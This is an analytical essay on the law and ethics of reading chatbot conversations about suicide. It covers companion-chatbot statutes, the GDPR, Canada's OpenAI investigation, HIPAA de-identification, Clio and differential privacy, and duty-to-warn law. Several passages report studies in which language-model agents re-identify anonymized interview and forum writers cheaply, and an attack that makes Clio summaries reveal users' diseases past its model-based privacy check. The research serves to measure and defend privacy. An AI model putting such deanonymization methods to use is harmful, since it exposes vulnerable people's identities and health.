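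Privacy laws like Washington's make it risky for a company to infer that someone is suicidal, but newer chatbot laws require companies to look for signs that users are. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson counts nearly a dozen states that have recently enacted laws requiring operators of companion chatbots to detect expressions of suicidal thinking or self-harm and direct users to crisis services.

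California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, broadly defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple conversations. ChatGPT could fit that definition, though OpenAI could argue that it is mainly a tool for other tasks. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

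From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports must give the number of crisis referrals and describe the operator's protocols, without users' personal information. SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thinking. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, notes that people can sue under the law without waiting for a regulator. An injured person can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

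Oregon's SB 1546, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, covers users' intent to self-harm as well as what they say openly. Hanson notes that an operator must infer this intent from indirect signals. Oregon, Washington and New Hampshire all allow private lawsuits. An operator in Washington will have to look for suicidal users under one law, while another law restricts what it does with the information it finds.

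Hanson argues that these duties conflict with data minimization, the principle that organizations should collect and keep only the personal data they need. To find people at risk, operators must analyze conversations closely and, in Hanson's view, retain sensitive health-related data. The conclusions of that analysis are then protected health data under Washington and Connecticut law. Hanson also points to privacy laws, such as Vermont's H 814, that require consent that people can later withdraw. If many users who discuss their mental health refuse or withdraw consent, developers will have less data from the people the detectors are supposed to help.

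The conflict over detection itself seems manageable. A program could scan a message, show a hotline number, add one to a counter and discard its conclusion. This would produce the total California requires without recording that the woman was suicidal. A court would probably read Washington's own chatbot law as permitting the detection it requires, but that duty to detect does not permit the company to keep her conversation for later research or to train a model on it.

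Finding out whether a detector works is much harder. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 users in danger, and both operators report 900 referrals. One may have referred 900 users who were in danger, while the other may have referred only 500, along with 400 who were fine. To tell the two apart, someone would have to examine conversations, including ones the software did not flag.

Hanson cites pilot studies in which language models responded well to explicit statements of suicidal intent but inconsistently to passive ones. In one test, a chatbot mistook a remark about thinking of death for a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. An operator that never reads unflagged conversations could miss such failures for years, and its annual report would show only fewer referrals. This is a good reason to let people check a small sample under strict conditions, but a weaker reason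 to keep everything, since operators can test for some failures with invented messages, as the researchers did.

Hanson suggests combining software with human reviewers and giving operators clearer legal protection when they try to balance safety and privacy. That protection would help, but lawmakers would also need to limit how many conversations reviewers may read and set a deadline for operators to delete them. Otherwise, legal protection for detection could become general permission to study people in crisis.

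### Europe's rules on health data

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing health data, which includes storing and reading it, unless an exception applies. The EU's highest court has held that the article can cover information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly. If the woman lived in Lyon, her message about suicide and a classifier's conclusion about her would both be health data under the GDPR, even though OpenAI is an American company.

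A company also needs one of the GDPR's general legal grounds for using personal data, such as a contract or its legitimate interests. But neither lifts Article 9's ban on processing health data. For a consumer chatbot, the most obvious exception is explicit consent, which requires more than accepting terms and conditions. Another exception allows processing to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Many suicidal adults are still capable of consenting, so a company can't safely rely on this exception for every crisis conversation.

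The GDPR has looser rules for scientific research. Researchers may generally reuse data collected for another purpose and store it for longer if they apply safeguards, such as collecting only what they need and replacing names with codes. Article 9 also has an exception for research, but it must rest on EU or national law, so a study that is lawful in one country may need explicit consent in another. European regulators expect scientific research to follow the methods and ethical standards of its field. A published study of how chatbots respond to suicidal users could meet that test, but work by contractors who rate replies to improve a product would be less likely to, even if it made the product safer.

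The GDPR calls data "pseudonymised" when someone has replaced the identifying details but separate information could still link it to a person. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU Court of Justice clarified in September 2025 when such data remains personal. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The board could link the codes to people but Deloitte could not, so the board argued that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands.

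The court held that pseudonymised data is personal data for a recipient only if that recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. But the board could identify them, so when it collected the comments, it had to judge from its own position whether it had a duty to tell them about recipients. The court also treated a person's opinions as information about that person.

If OpenAI replaced the woman's name with a code and gave her conversation to a university researcher, the conversation would still be personal data for OpenAI. OpenAI would have to tell users about such recipients when it collected their data. For the researcher, the conversation might fall outside the GDPR if the researcher could not realistically identify her. That would be hard to establish if the text still mentioned her town, her job and her brother. The ruling therefore helps researchers who receive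 scores or short coded extracts more than those who receive whole transcripts.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would write a version of the court's approach into the definition of personal data. It would also define scientific research to allow commercial aims, and permit some sensitive data to remain in AI training if developers take steps to avoid and remove it. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition of personal data, which they thought went further than the court had. The changes will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt them.

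Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Italy has already used these powers to fine the maker of Replika, a chatbot that people confide in, €5 million.

### What Canada's privacy commissioners found

Canadian regulators have examined the use of ChatGPT conversations more directly. On May 6, 2026, the federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results of a joint investigation into OpenAI. It covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. The commissioners looked at training rather than safety research, but their reasoning about consent is relevant to both.

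In *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, 2026), the commissioners accepted that OpenAI had a legitimate need to train its models on users' conversations. OpenAI's safeguards persuaded them. The company had separated conversations from accounts, filtered out some identifiers, used only a small subset of conversations, and told its human trainers to exclude personal information. The filter left in sensitive material such as opinions, but the commissioners still found the benefits proportionate to the remaining risk. They were much more critical of OpenAI's collection of personal information from public websites, which they found too broad.

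A proportionate use can still require permission. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the federal, British Columbia and Alberta commissioners found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent instead of relying on implied consent. They reasoned that sensitive information could still end up in the training data, and that many users probably did not expect their conversations to be used for training or know that human trainers might review them. Both reasons apply strongly to crisis conversations.

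Quebec's regulator found that OpenAI had properly informed people who had accounts or had downloaded the app, but not those using the free web version. It also concluded that the training setting should have been off by default. With that default, the woman's conversation would not be used for training unless she chose to allow it, perhaps when she was calmer.

OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but made several commitments. It promised to tell logged-out ChatGPT users, before their first message, that their chats may be reviewed and used for training, and to advise them not to share sensitive information. The notice would be an improvement, but the advice is little use to someone who opened the chatbot because they have nobody else to tell. OpenAI also said it had replaced its old filter with one that found 98% to 99% of the personal details in a public test set, after training on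 a small part of that set.

The commissioners disagreed about whether this was enough. The federal office considered the complaint conditionally resolved, partly because the public now knows more about how companies train AI. By this reasoning, a company that uses data without proper consent for long enough may help create the expectation that later excuses it. But sensitivity is a separate ground for requiring express consent, and greater public awareness does not make a message about suicide less sensitive. Quebec considered the consent issue unresolved. British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI's measures still did not meet their consent requirements, mainly because its models were trained on data scraped from the internet.

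The federal commissioner can only make recommendations, while the provincial offices can issue orders. OpenAI agreed to send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met its commitments, so they can check more than its published policies.

### One conversation under three sets of rules

The table shows how the main rules apply to the woman's message on an ordinary ChatGPT account. It includes HIPAA for comparison, since HIPAA would apply only if a clinic or health plan had provided the chatbot.

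| | Research ethics rules (US Common Rule) | Platform terms (OpenAI) | Health or privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers them | Research on identifiable people that the US government funds or regulates | Using ChatGPT | HIPAA: a health provider, health plan or their contractor holds the record. Washington: the data reveals a consumer's health. GDPR: a company handles personal data of someone in the EU, with stricter rules for health data |
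| Who is bound | Institutions and researchers doing covered work | OpenAI and the user | HIPAA: health organizations and their contractors. Washington and GDPR: OpenAI too |
| What permission is needed | Informed consent or a board's waiver, unless the study is exempt | Acceptance of the terms, with an opt-out from training | HIPAA: authorization or a waiver for research. Washington: consent for a stated purpose, unless the service requires the data. GDPR: explicit consent or another exception, such as research under EU or national law |
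| What limits reuse | The study plan the board approved | The broad purposes in OpenAI's policy, which include research | HIPAA: permitted uses and limits on access. Washington: the purpose the user agreed to. GDPR: compatible purposes and data minimization |
| Who checks | An ethics board and federal agencies | OpenAI itself, and the FTC if it misleads users | HIPAA: HHS. Washington: the attorney general and courts. GDPR: data protection authorities and courts |
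| Penalty | Suspension of the study or loss of federal funding | A lawsuit or FTC action against OpenAI | HIPAA: fines, and criminal charges for some deliberate violations. Washington: civil penalties and private lawsuits. GDPR: fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, and compensation claims |

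## How far a conversation can be de-identified

Many research and privacy rules apply less strictly, or not at all, once nobody can readily tell whose conversation it is. De-identification means removing or altering details so that a record is hard to link to a person, and re-identification means linking it back. Deleting the woman's name from her late-night message would not be enough, because a reader who knows her could recognize her from the mentions of her town, job and brother.

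### HIPAA's two methods

HIPAA rarely covers chatbot conversations, but its standard for de-identifying health records is a useful test for a chat log because it is unusually specific. HHS describes two ways a clinic or health plan can meet the standard.

Under the Safe Harbor method, the clinic deletes 18 kinds of identifiers that belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. The list includes names, phone numbers, email and IP addresses, account numbers, full-face photographs and, as a catch-all, any other unique number, characteristic or code. The clinic must delete any place smaller than a state, though it may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It may keep only the year of any date directly related to the patient. The clinic must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify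 the patient from what remains.

Under the Expert Determination method, someone with suitable statistical or scientific knowledge assesses the risk that the expected recipient could identify a patient, and documents the analysis. The risk must be "very small", even if the recipient combines the data with other information that is reasonably available. HHS sets no number for "very small" and doesn't require the expert to hold a particular academic degree. Some experts put a time limit on their findings because technology and public data change.

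Safe Harbor is cheaper and more predictable, but it works better for tabular data than for narratives. If a clinic held the woman's message, it would have to delete her town and the names of her employer and brother. It could usually keep her age, an ordinary job title and the fact that she has a brother. HHS applies the same list to free text, with some odd results. A clinic must remove a note that a patient is the executive vice president of the state university, but it may keep a stand-alone "Newark, NJ" if nobody can tell how the place relates to the patient.

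HHS acknowledges that narratives about a patient's history or lifestyle may readily identify the person. A clinic must have no actual knowledge that someone could identify its patients from the data, but this requirement only partly addresses the problem, because reading studies about re-identification does not by itself count as such knowledge. A clinic that uses either de-identification method properly may share the data without further restriction under HIPAA's privacy rules, although HHS says some risk always remains.

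### How few people fit a description

Suppose the woman's town has 20,000 people and 10% of them, or 2,000, use ChatGPT in a given week. If OpenAI's 2025 estimate holds there, 0.15% of those users, or three people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent that week. If users' ages are spread evenly over 60 years, one in 60 is 24, so the expected number of 24-year-old users who show these signs is 0.05. If a record describes such a person, there is only about a 5% chance that anyone else in town fits it.

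The result depends on several assumptions. The 10% figure is invented, OpenAI's rate is an average over all its users, and the calculation treats age as unrelated to using ChatGPT or being suicidal. Young adults probably use chatbots more than retired people do. If suicidal users were five times as likely to be 24 as an even spread of ages implies, the expected number would rise to 0.25, and the woman would still have about a 78% chance of being the only one. The result also depends on the period covered. If three different people showed these signs every week for a year, 2.6 of them would be 24 under the original assumptions, so hiding the date protects her a little.

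Hiding the town protects her much more. In a state of six million people, the original assumptions give 900 suicidal users a week, of whom 15 would be aged 24. But if one person in 500 does her job, the expected number falls to 0.03, which is lower than the figure for the town. Free text is full of details like this, such as an illness, a recent move or a brother in the navy. Thousands of people may share each detail, but a combination that nobody else shares can identify someone without a name.

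HHS explains that even when only one person fits a description, identifying them also requires a source of names and a way to connect it to the record. No public register lists suicidal people, and assuming the same even spread of ages, the town has about 330 residents aged 24, so a stranger who knew only her town and age could not tell which of them wrote the message. Her brother, a colleague or a former partner could name her from memory. News reports can also reveal names, which is a risk for participants in the Stanford-led study of 19 people's chat logs if the press has covered their cases.

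### What re-identification studies have found

The best-known early failure involved web searches. In August 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by roughly 650,000 people for academic research, with each username replaced by a number. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia by reading her searches. AOL took the file down, but others had already copied it.

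Language models can now do much of the work of identifying an anonymous writer. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked models to infer traits such as location, income and sex from real Reddit users' comments. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and anonymizing the text did not prevent such inferences. Several correct guesses together leave few people who could have written the comments, even though a trait such as income does not reveal a name by itself.

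In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work. The company had removed some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. Using a language model that could search the web, Li linked six of the 24 to specific publications. Some were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

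Li notified Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, which many could reasonably have taken as a promise of anonymity.

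Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested an AI agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because their profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, the agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. In a larger test of matching forum accounts to LinkedIn profiles, their system found 45.1% of the true matches, with 1% of its claimed matches wrong. An older technique without language models found 0.1% at the same error rate. The researchers caution that people who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page may not care much about anonymity, so they are probably easier to identify than most.

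Lermen and colleagues also tried to identify the participants in 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged that they had identified nine. Like Li, they selected interviews that discussed past research, so the success rates overstate the risk to a typical participant. Of all 125 scientists, Li linked about 5% to a publication, and Lermen and colleagues identified about 7%. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) later examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks. None of these researchers could be certain of their matches, because the published data does not include the participants' identities.

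Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had identified themselves online. The five most successful model setups each identified between 47% and 48% of the people. Three models that anyone can download identified 15% to 28% using only what they had learned in training. Chatbot companies can make their products refuse requests to identify people, but they can't control models that people run themselves.

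These rates do not transfer directly to crisis conversations, because a scientist's project can be matched to a public paper, while a personal crisis usually leaves nothing online to match. But people use the same chatbot for many things. The woman opened her account to get help with a job application, which probably described her education and career much as a LinkedIn page would. If a researcher received her whole history, the application from March could identify her as the person who wrote about suicide in October. Separating a user's conversations would reduce this risk, but it would also hide warning signs that build up over several conversations.

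### Filters that mask personal details

A privacy filter is software that finds personal details in text and covers them. OpenAI released one, called Privacy Filter, in April 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) reports that its uses include removing names and bank account numbers from text that developers use to train AI. OpenAI built it to divide text into tokens (words or parts of words) and classify each one as part of a personal detail or not. The model uses the text on both sides of a token, which should help it distinguish a person called Jordan from the country. Software can then mask the labeled text.

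OpenAI told Canada's privacy commissioners that its newer filter finds 98% to 99% of personal details. Even at that rate, many long conversations would still contain some. If each conversation had 50 personal details and the filter's misses were independent of each other, about 40% of conversations would keep at least one detail at a 99% detection rate, and about 64% would at 98%.

A filter that found every name and address could still leave enough information to identify someone. Wen and Li tested this on 143 of their artificial interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. A standard tool for masking names, places and similar items changed only 0.42% of the characters. After masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews, and the models' average success rate fell from 75.1% to 62.0%. Because the sample included only interviews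 where a model had already succeeded, 85.3% is not the risk for a typical interview, but it shows how little masking helps people who are already identifiable.

Heavier editing worked better. Wen and Li trained a small model to find identifying passages, and deleting those passages reduced average success to 35.1%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34.2%, though some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. False details can also point to someone else, so a reader of a crisis conversation could come to believe that an uninvolved person was suicidal.

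### Clio and minimum group sizes

Researchers can avoid releasing transcripts at all by using aggregate analysis, in which software studies many conversations and reports only totals or summaries. Anthropic's version, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) presented in *Clio*, works as follows:

1. A language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private information.
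2. Software groups similar answers together and discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. Another model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. A final model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

A researcher might learn how many people asked for help with loneliness without seeing what any of them wrote. When Anthropic ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations, its own audit found no private information in the final summaries. In a separate test with nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category.

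Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The teams received only summaries and totals that Anthropic's staff had reviewed. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

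In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion. They ran a copy of Clio on 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset and added artificial medical ones. They simulated an outsider who tampered with the data and already knew a target's age, gender and one symptom. When Clio used Claude models, the outsider learned the target's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess without Clio. In a test with 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, the outsider exposed only 2% of the targets, but every disease the outsider named with confidence was correct.

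Annamalai and colleagues tested four families of models and found 163 summaries from which the outsider had learned a disease. The model that performs Clio's final check rejected none of them and gave more than half the highest privacy score, partly because they contained no names. It looked for details that identify someone on their own, whereas the outsider combined ordinary ones.

Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but extremely difficult, because an outsider would not know when a study was taking place or what it was about, and would have to get past random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people they know, might have that information. Anthropic's argument is strong for a single study with a few trusted partners, but it weakens as more people learn about studies in advance.

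Clio's privacy also makes its mistakes harder to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation without offering "nothing" as an answer, it will find a fault every time. In a study of crisis conversations, this would exaggerate how often the chatbot did harm.

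The protections also depend on what Clio is used for. When Anthropic uses it to find people who break its rules, the company drops the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorized staff can link the results to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues explain that the company could not otherwise act against those users. The woman would therefore have more privacy in a published study of how people use Claude than in an internal search for dangerous conversations.

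### Differential privacy and Urania

Clio's designers tested its privacy but could not prove it. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the results of an analysis will be almost as likely whether or not any one record is included. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ by one record, and let *M* be an analysis that includes some randomness. *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*:

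Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where it fails. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, including the woman's conversation can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7. The guarantee holds whatever else a reader knows about her, including details about her town, job and brother.

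Analysts usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise. To publish a count of suicidal users, for example, they draw a random number from a suitable distribution and add it to the true count. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise, which makes the published count less accurate.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to chatbot conversations. A language model first extracts a summary and keywords from each conversation. An algorithm with built-in noise then groups similar conversations. For each group, the system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones. A language model writes the group's description from those keywords, so a detail only one person mentioned is very unlikely to appear in it. Google has since used Urania to study people's requests for AI images, according to *How are viral trends different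 from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

Annamalai and colleagues tested Urania with the same simulated outsider. With Claude models and ε set to 25, 48% of the diseases the outsider confidently named were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. At an ε of 50, the figure was 65%, and 100% with another family of models. These settings are far too weak for a meaningful guarantee, because an ε of 25 allows a result to become about 72 billion times as likely. Annamalai and colleagues chose them mainly to compare Urania with Clio's final check, and say that real systems typically use smaller values.

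Stronger privacy settings make the results less useful. Evaluators preferred Urania's descriptions to those of a similar system without the privacy guarantee, but Annamalai and colleagues note that Urania covered substantially fewer topics even with weak privacy settings. The missing topics are probably the uncommon ones, because noise affects small groups most.

Urania's guarantee also covers one conversation rather than one person. If the woman wrote to the chatbot on 20 nights, ε would in effect rise from 0.1 to 2 for her, and the factor limiting what the results could reveal about her would rise from 1.1 to about 7.4. People who return to a chatbot repeatedly during a long crisis would therefore get weaker protection than someone who used it once.

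### Why rare crises are the hardest case

Suppose a researcher takes a random sample of 100,000 ChatGPT users. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, software would flag about 150 of them for signs of suicidal planning or intent. Annamalai and colleagues use 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size, and report that OpenAI published results from one study only when they covered at least 100 users. A group of 150 exceeds both minimums, so the researcher could report how often the chatbot suggested a helpline.

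But the researcher may want to know whether the chatbot fails a particular group, such as new mothers or veterans. A subgroup that makes up 5% of the 150 would have seven or eight people, too few to report safely. Leaving it out of the table may not hide it. If the table gives a total of 150 and the other subgroups add up to 143, a reader can work out that the omitted subgroup has seven people. Anthropic counts such subtraction as a privacy harm only if it leads to something worse, such as exposing a fact about an identifiable person.

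Noise would not solve the problem. With ε at 1, the standard method for a single count keeps the published figure within about three of the true one 95% of the time. A count of 150 would remain useful, but a count of seven could appear as anything from four to ten. If the chatbot had given two of the seven a dangerous answer, the published figure might be zero or five. With ε at 0.1, the noise could reach 30 in either direction, making a count of seven meaningless.

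A larger sample would help, but the researcher would need about 1.3 million users to find 100 people in the 5% subgroup. OpenAI has far more users than that, but a smaller company may not. A sample of 250,000 users, similar in size to the samples in Anthropic's pilot, would contain only about 19 people in the subgroup. Another drawback is that software would have to analyze the private conversations of more than a million people so that nobody could recognize a few of them in a table.

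Conversations about crises may also need larger minimum group sizes than those about other subjects. Anthropic observes that narrowing a group to twenty real people is much less serious if they like swimming than if they want advice on ending a relationship. Suicidal thoughts are more sensitive than either. A description that is too specific can expose the members of even a large group. For example, classmates who read a summary about suicidal students at one small college might try to guess who they were.

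A minimum group size cannot help researchers study a single disastrous conversation. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, such as one example of extreme misuse. It would probably also miss one conversation in which a chatbot encouraged someone to die. A safety team would urgently need to see that conversation, and somebody would have to read it to learn from it.

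### What editing removes along with identity

If someone has to read a transcript, removing more detail will protect the user better but leave less to learn from. HHS accepts that de-identification loses information. In a crisis conversation, the details that identify the person are often the ones that determine whether the chatbot's answer was good.

Suppose the woman wrote that she lost her job at a bakery on Tuesday and that the only person she trusts is her brother, who lives nearby. The table shows how an editor might handle these details.

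| Detail | What it tells a safety researcher | Safer version | What the safer version loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is 24 | Whether the chatbot should have treated her as an adult | "In her twenties" | Little, in most studies |
| The name of her town | Whether the services it suggested were available there | Her country | Whether local help existed |
| She lost her job at a bakery on Tuesday | Whether the chatbot noticed a very recent loss | "Lost her job this week" | Any pressures particular to her work |
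| Her brother lives nearby and she trusts him | Whether the chatbot missed someone who could have come over | "A trusted relative nearby" | Little, unless the study is about families |

An automatic filter would probably make cruder changes. If it replaced "Tuesday" with a blank, a reader could not tell whether the user had lost her job three days ago or three years ago. The chatbot's calm reply might then look reasonable even though it had missed an emergency. False details could be worse, because a researcher who read "last year" instead of "Tuesday" would judge the reply against facts the chatbot never had.

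A careful editor could avoid most of these mistakes, but only by reading the original, so one person has to see the woman's identifying details before they can be hidden from other readers. Careful editing is also slow, so it suits a study of 50 transcripts better than one of 50,000.

Restricting access lets researchers keep more detail. HHS mentions agreements in which recipients promise not to identify anyone, and Crisis Text Line's academic pilot kept its data on remote machines that blocked copying. These measures work well against strangers but don't stop a researcher from recognizing someone by accident. In an example from HHS, an employee could recognize a relative from the details of a series of operations. A research team could lower that risk by assigning a user's transcript to someone who lives in another state, if it has kept a record of the user's state.

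## When someone who reads a conversation must act on it

A researcher who reads the woman's late-night message may be the only person who knows that she planned to end her life. It is unclear whether the researcher has to act. The usual starting point is the duty to warn, an obligation to alert a possible victim, the authorities or someone close to the person when that person appears to be at risk or a threat to others. US courts and legislatures developed it for therapists whose patients threatened other people, and it is poorly suited to a researcher who finds a suicidal stranger's messages in a chat log.

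### The Tarasoff case

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help confine Poddar. Officers detained him, decided he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The hospital's director of psychiatry then ordered staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on October 27.

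The victim's parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California had to decide only whether they had a case, so it assumed their account of events was true. It held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if the therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person. Depending on the case, reasonable care might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The name "duty to warn" is therefore slightly misleading, because a therapist can sometimes protect the victim without warning anyone.

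The court based the therapist's duty on the therapist's relationship with the patient. Under the common law, people generally don't have to control someone else's conduct or warn those it endangers unless they have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, so they had no duty to warn her, even though they had held him in custody and, according to her parents, knew why the psychologist wanted him confined.

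The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court accepted that prediction is difficult, but thought the lives that warnings might save justified some unnecessary ones. It also took seriously the argument that patients would stop speaking openly. Patients often voice threats and seldom carry them out, so the court told therapists not to reveal threats routinely. They should break a confidence only when necessary to avert danger to others, and then as discreetly as possible.

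Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had predicted the killing. He would not have held a therapist liable for missing a danger that colleagues might have spotted. This distinction matters for a company that stores millions of conversations. If its duty depends on what a reader has actually concluded, it can avoid the duty by not reading, but a duty that extends to what it should have noticed gives it a reason to read far more of everyone's conversations.

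### Whom the duty binds

Other states followed California to different degrees. *The Tarasoff Rule*, a survey of state law, lists 34 states with a duty to warn or protect, 23 by statute and 11 through court decisions. Ten states and the District of Columbia allow but do not require therapists to break confidentiality over a threat, and six states offer no guidance. The survey is several years old, and some states have changed their rules since.

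The statutes also differ in what triggers the duty. According to *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, some require imminent danger and others serious danger, and some apply only when there is an identifiable victim. The study found 70 appeals between 1985 and 2006, only six of which were verdicts for the plaintiff. Giving a warning can also create legal risk for a therapist, and a court held one psychiatrist who did so liable for breach of confidentiality.

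HIPAA's privacy rule lets a health provider, such as a therapist, disclose information without the patient's permission if the provider believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to a person or the public. The disclosure must go to someone reasonably able to help, who may be the target of the threat. The person under threat may also be the patient, so a clinic could call a suicidal patient's brother. The rule permits these disclosures but does not require them, so any obligation to make them has to come from state law or professional standards.

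*Tarasoff* concerned danger to someone other than the patient. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), parents sued a psychiatrist who had not told them that their daughter was at risk of suicide, and a California appeals court declined to extend *Tarasoff* to suicide. Psychiatrists must still treat suicidal patients with reasonable care, but that is a duty to the patient rather than a duty to inform the family.

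There is a good reason to treat the two kinds of danger differently. Tarasoff could not protect herself from a threat she had never heard of, whereas the woman in the example knows what she is planning. Alerting her brother would reveal her secret for her own sake, perhaps against her wishes. But a suicidal crisis may pass within hours, and she may then be grateful that someone interfered.

State duty-to-warn laws mostly name mental health professionals, so they do not clearly apply to researchers or AI companies. A company could argue that it is like the campus police in *Tarasoff*, because it may know of a threat but does not treat anyone. Someone suing the company could answer that it invites people to confide, monitors what they write and employs trained reviewers to judge the danger, which is more of a relationship than the police had. The court left open whether a foreseeable danger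 could create a duty without a special relationship.

Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the US Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving users' messages to the government, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury to any person, which would seem to include a suicidal user. Van Dort finds no US law that requires a provider to report a serious threat. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report some threats to life, but only when they involve suspected crimes, so it would not normally cover a person who is a danger only to herself.

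Van Dort proposes a mandatory reporting system for the United States, modeled on the one for child exploitation material. Providers would send serious threats to a tipline, and independent experts would decide which ones to pass to the police. This would take difficult decisions away from companies, which have their own interests. It could also produce an enormous number of reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports to the child exploitation tipline in the first half of 2026. Reviewers can often recognize such material from the file itself, whereas an apparent threat may be a joke, a line of fiction or an angry thought. A company facing fines for failing to report would probably send in the doubtful cases too.

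### What researchers owe the people they study

In 1989, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Alan Rosenbaum asked whether the duty to protect applied to researchers. They concluded that some of the reasons courts had given for imposing it on therapists could apply to researchers in certain circumstances. They advised researchers to prepare for this in ways that would disrupt their studies as little as possible.

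The law has not become much clearer. *The Legal Implications of Report Back in Household Exposure Studies* finds that only Maryland's highest court has given researchers specific duties of care. In a case about lead paint, the court held that researchers whose studies offer participants no treatment must protect them from unreasonable harm and promptly tell them about hazards. Those duties concern dangers that arise from the study, but the woman was in danger before any researcher opened her conversation.

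One argument against a broad duty is that researchers and clinicians have different jobs. *A genetic researcher's devil's dilemma* contrasts a clinician, who owes patients care, with an observational researcher, whose main duty is to produce knowledge while respecting participants' rights. Participants tell researchers sensitive things because the researchers promise confidentiality. This argument is weaker for chat logs, because the woman never received a researcher's promise and never chose to take part.

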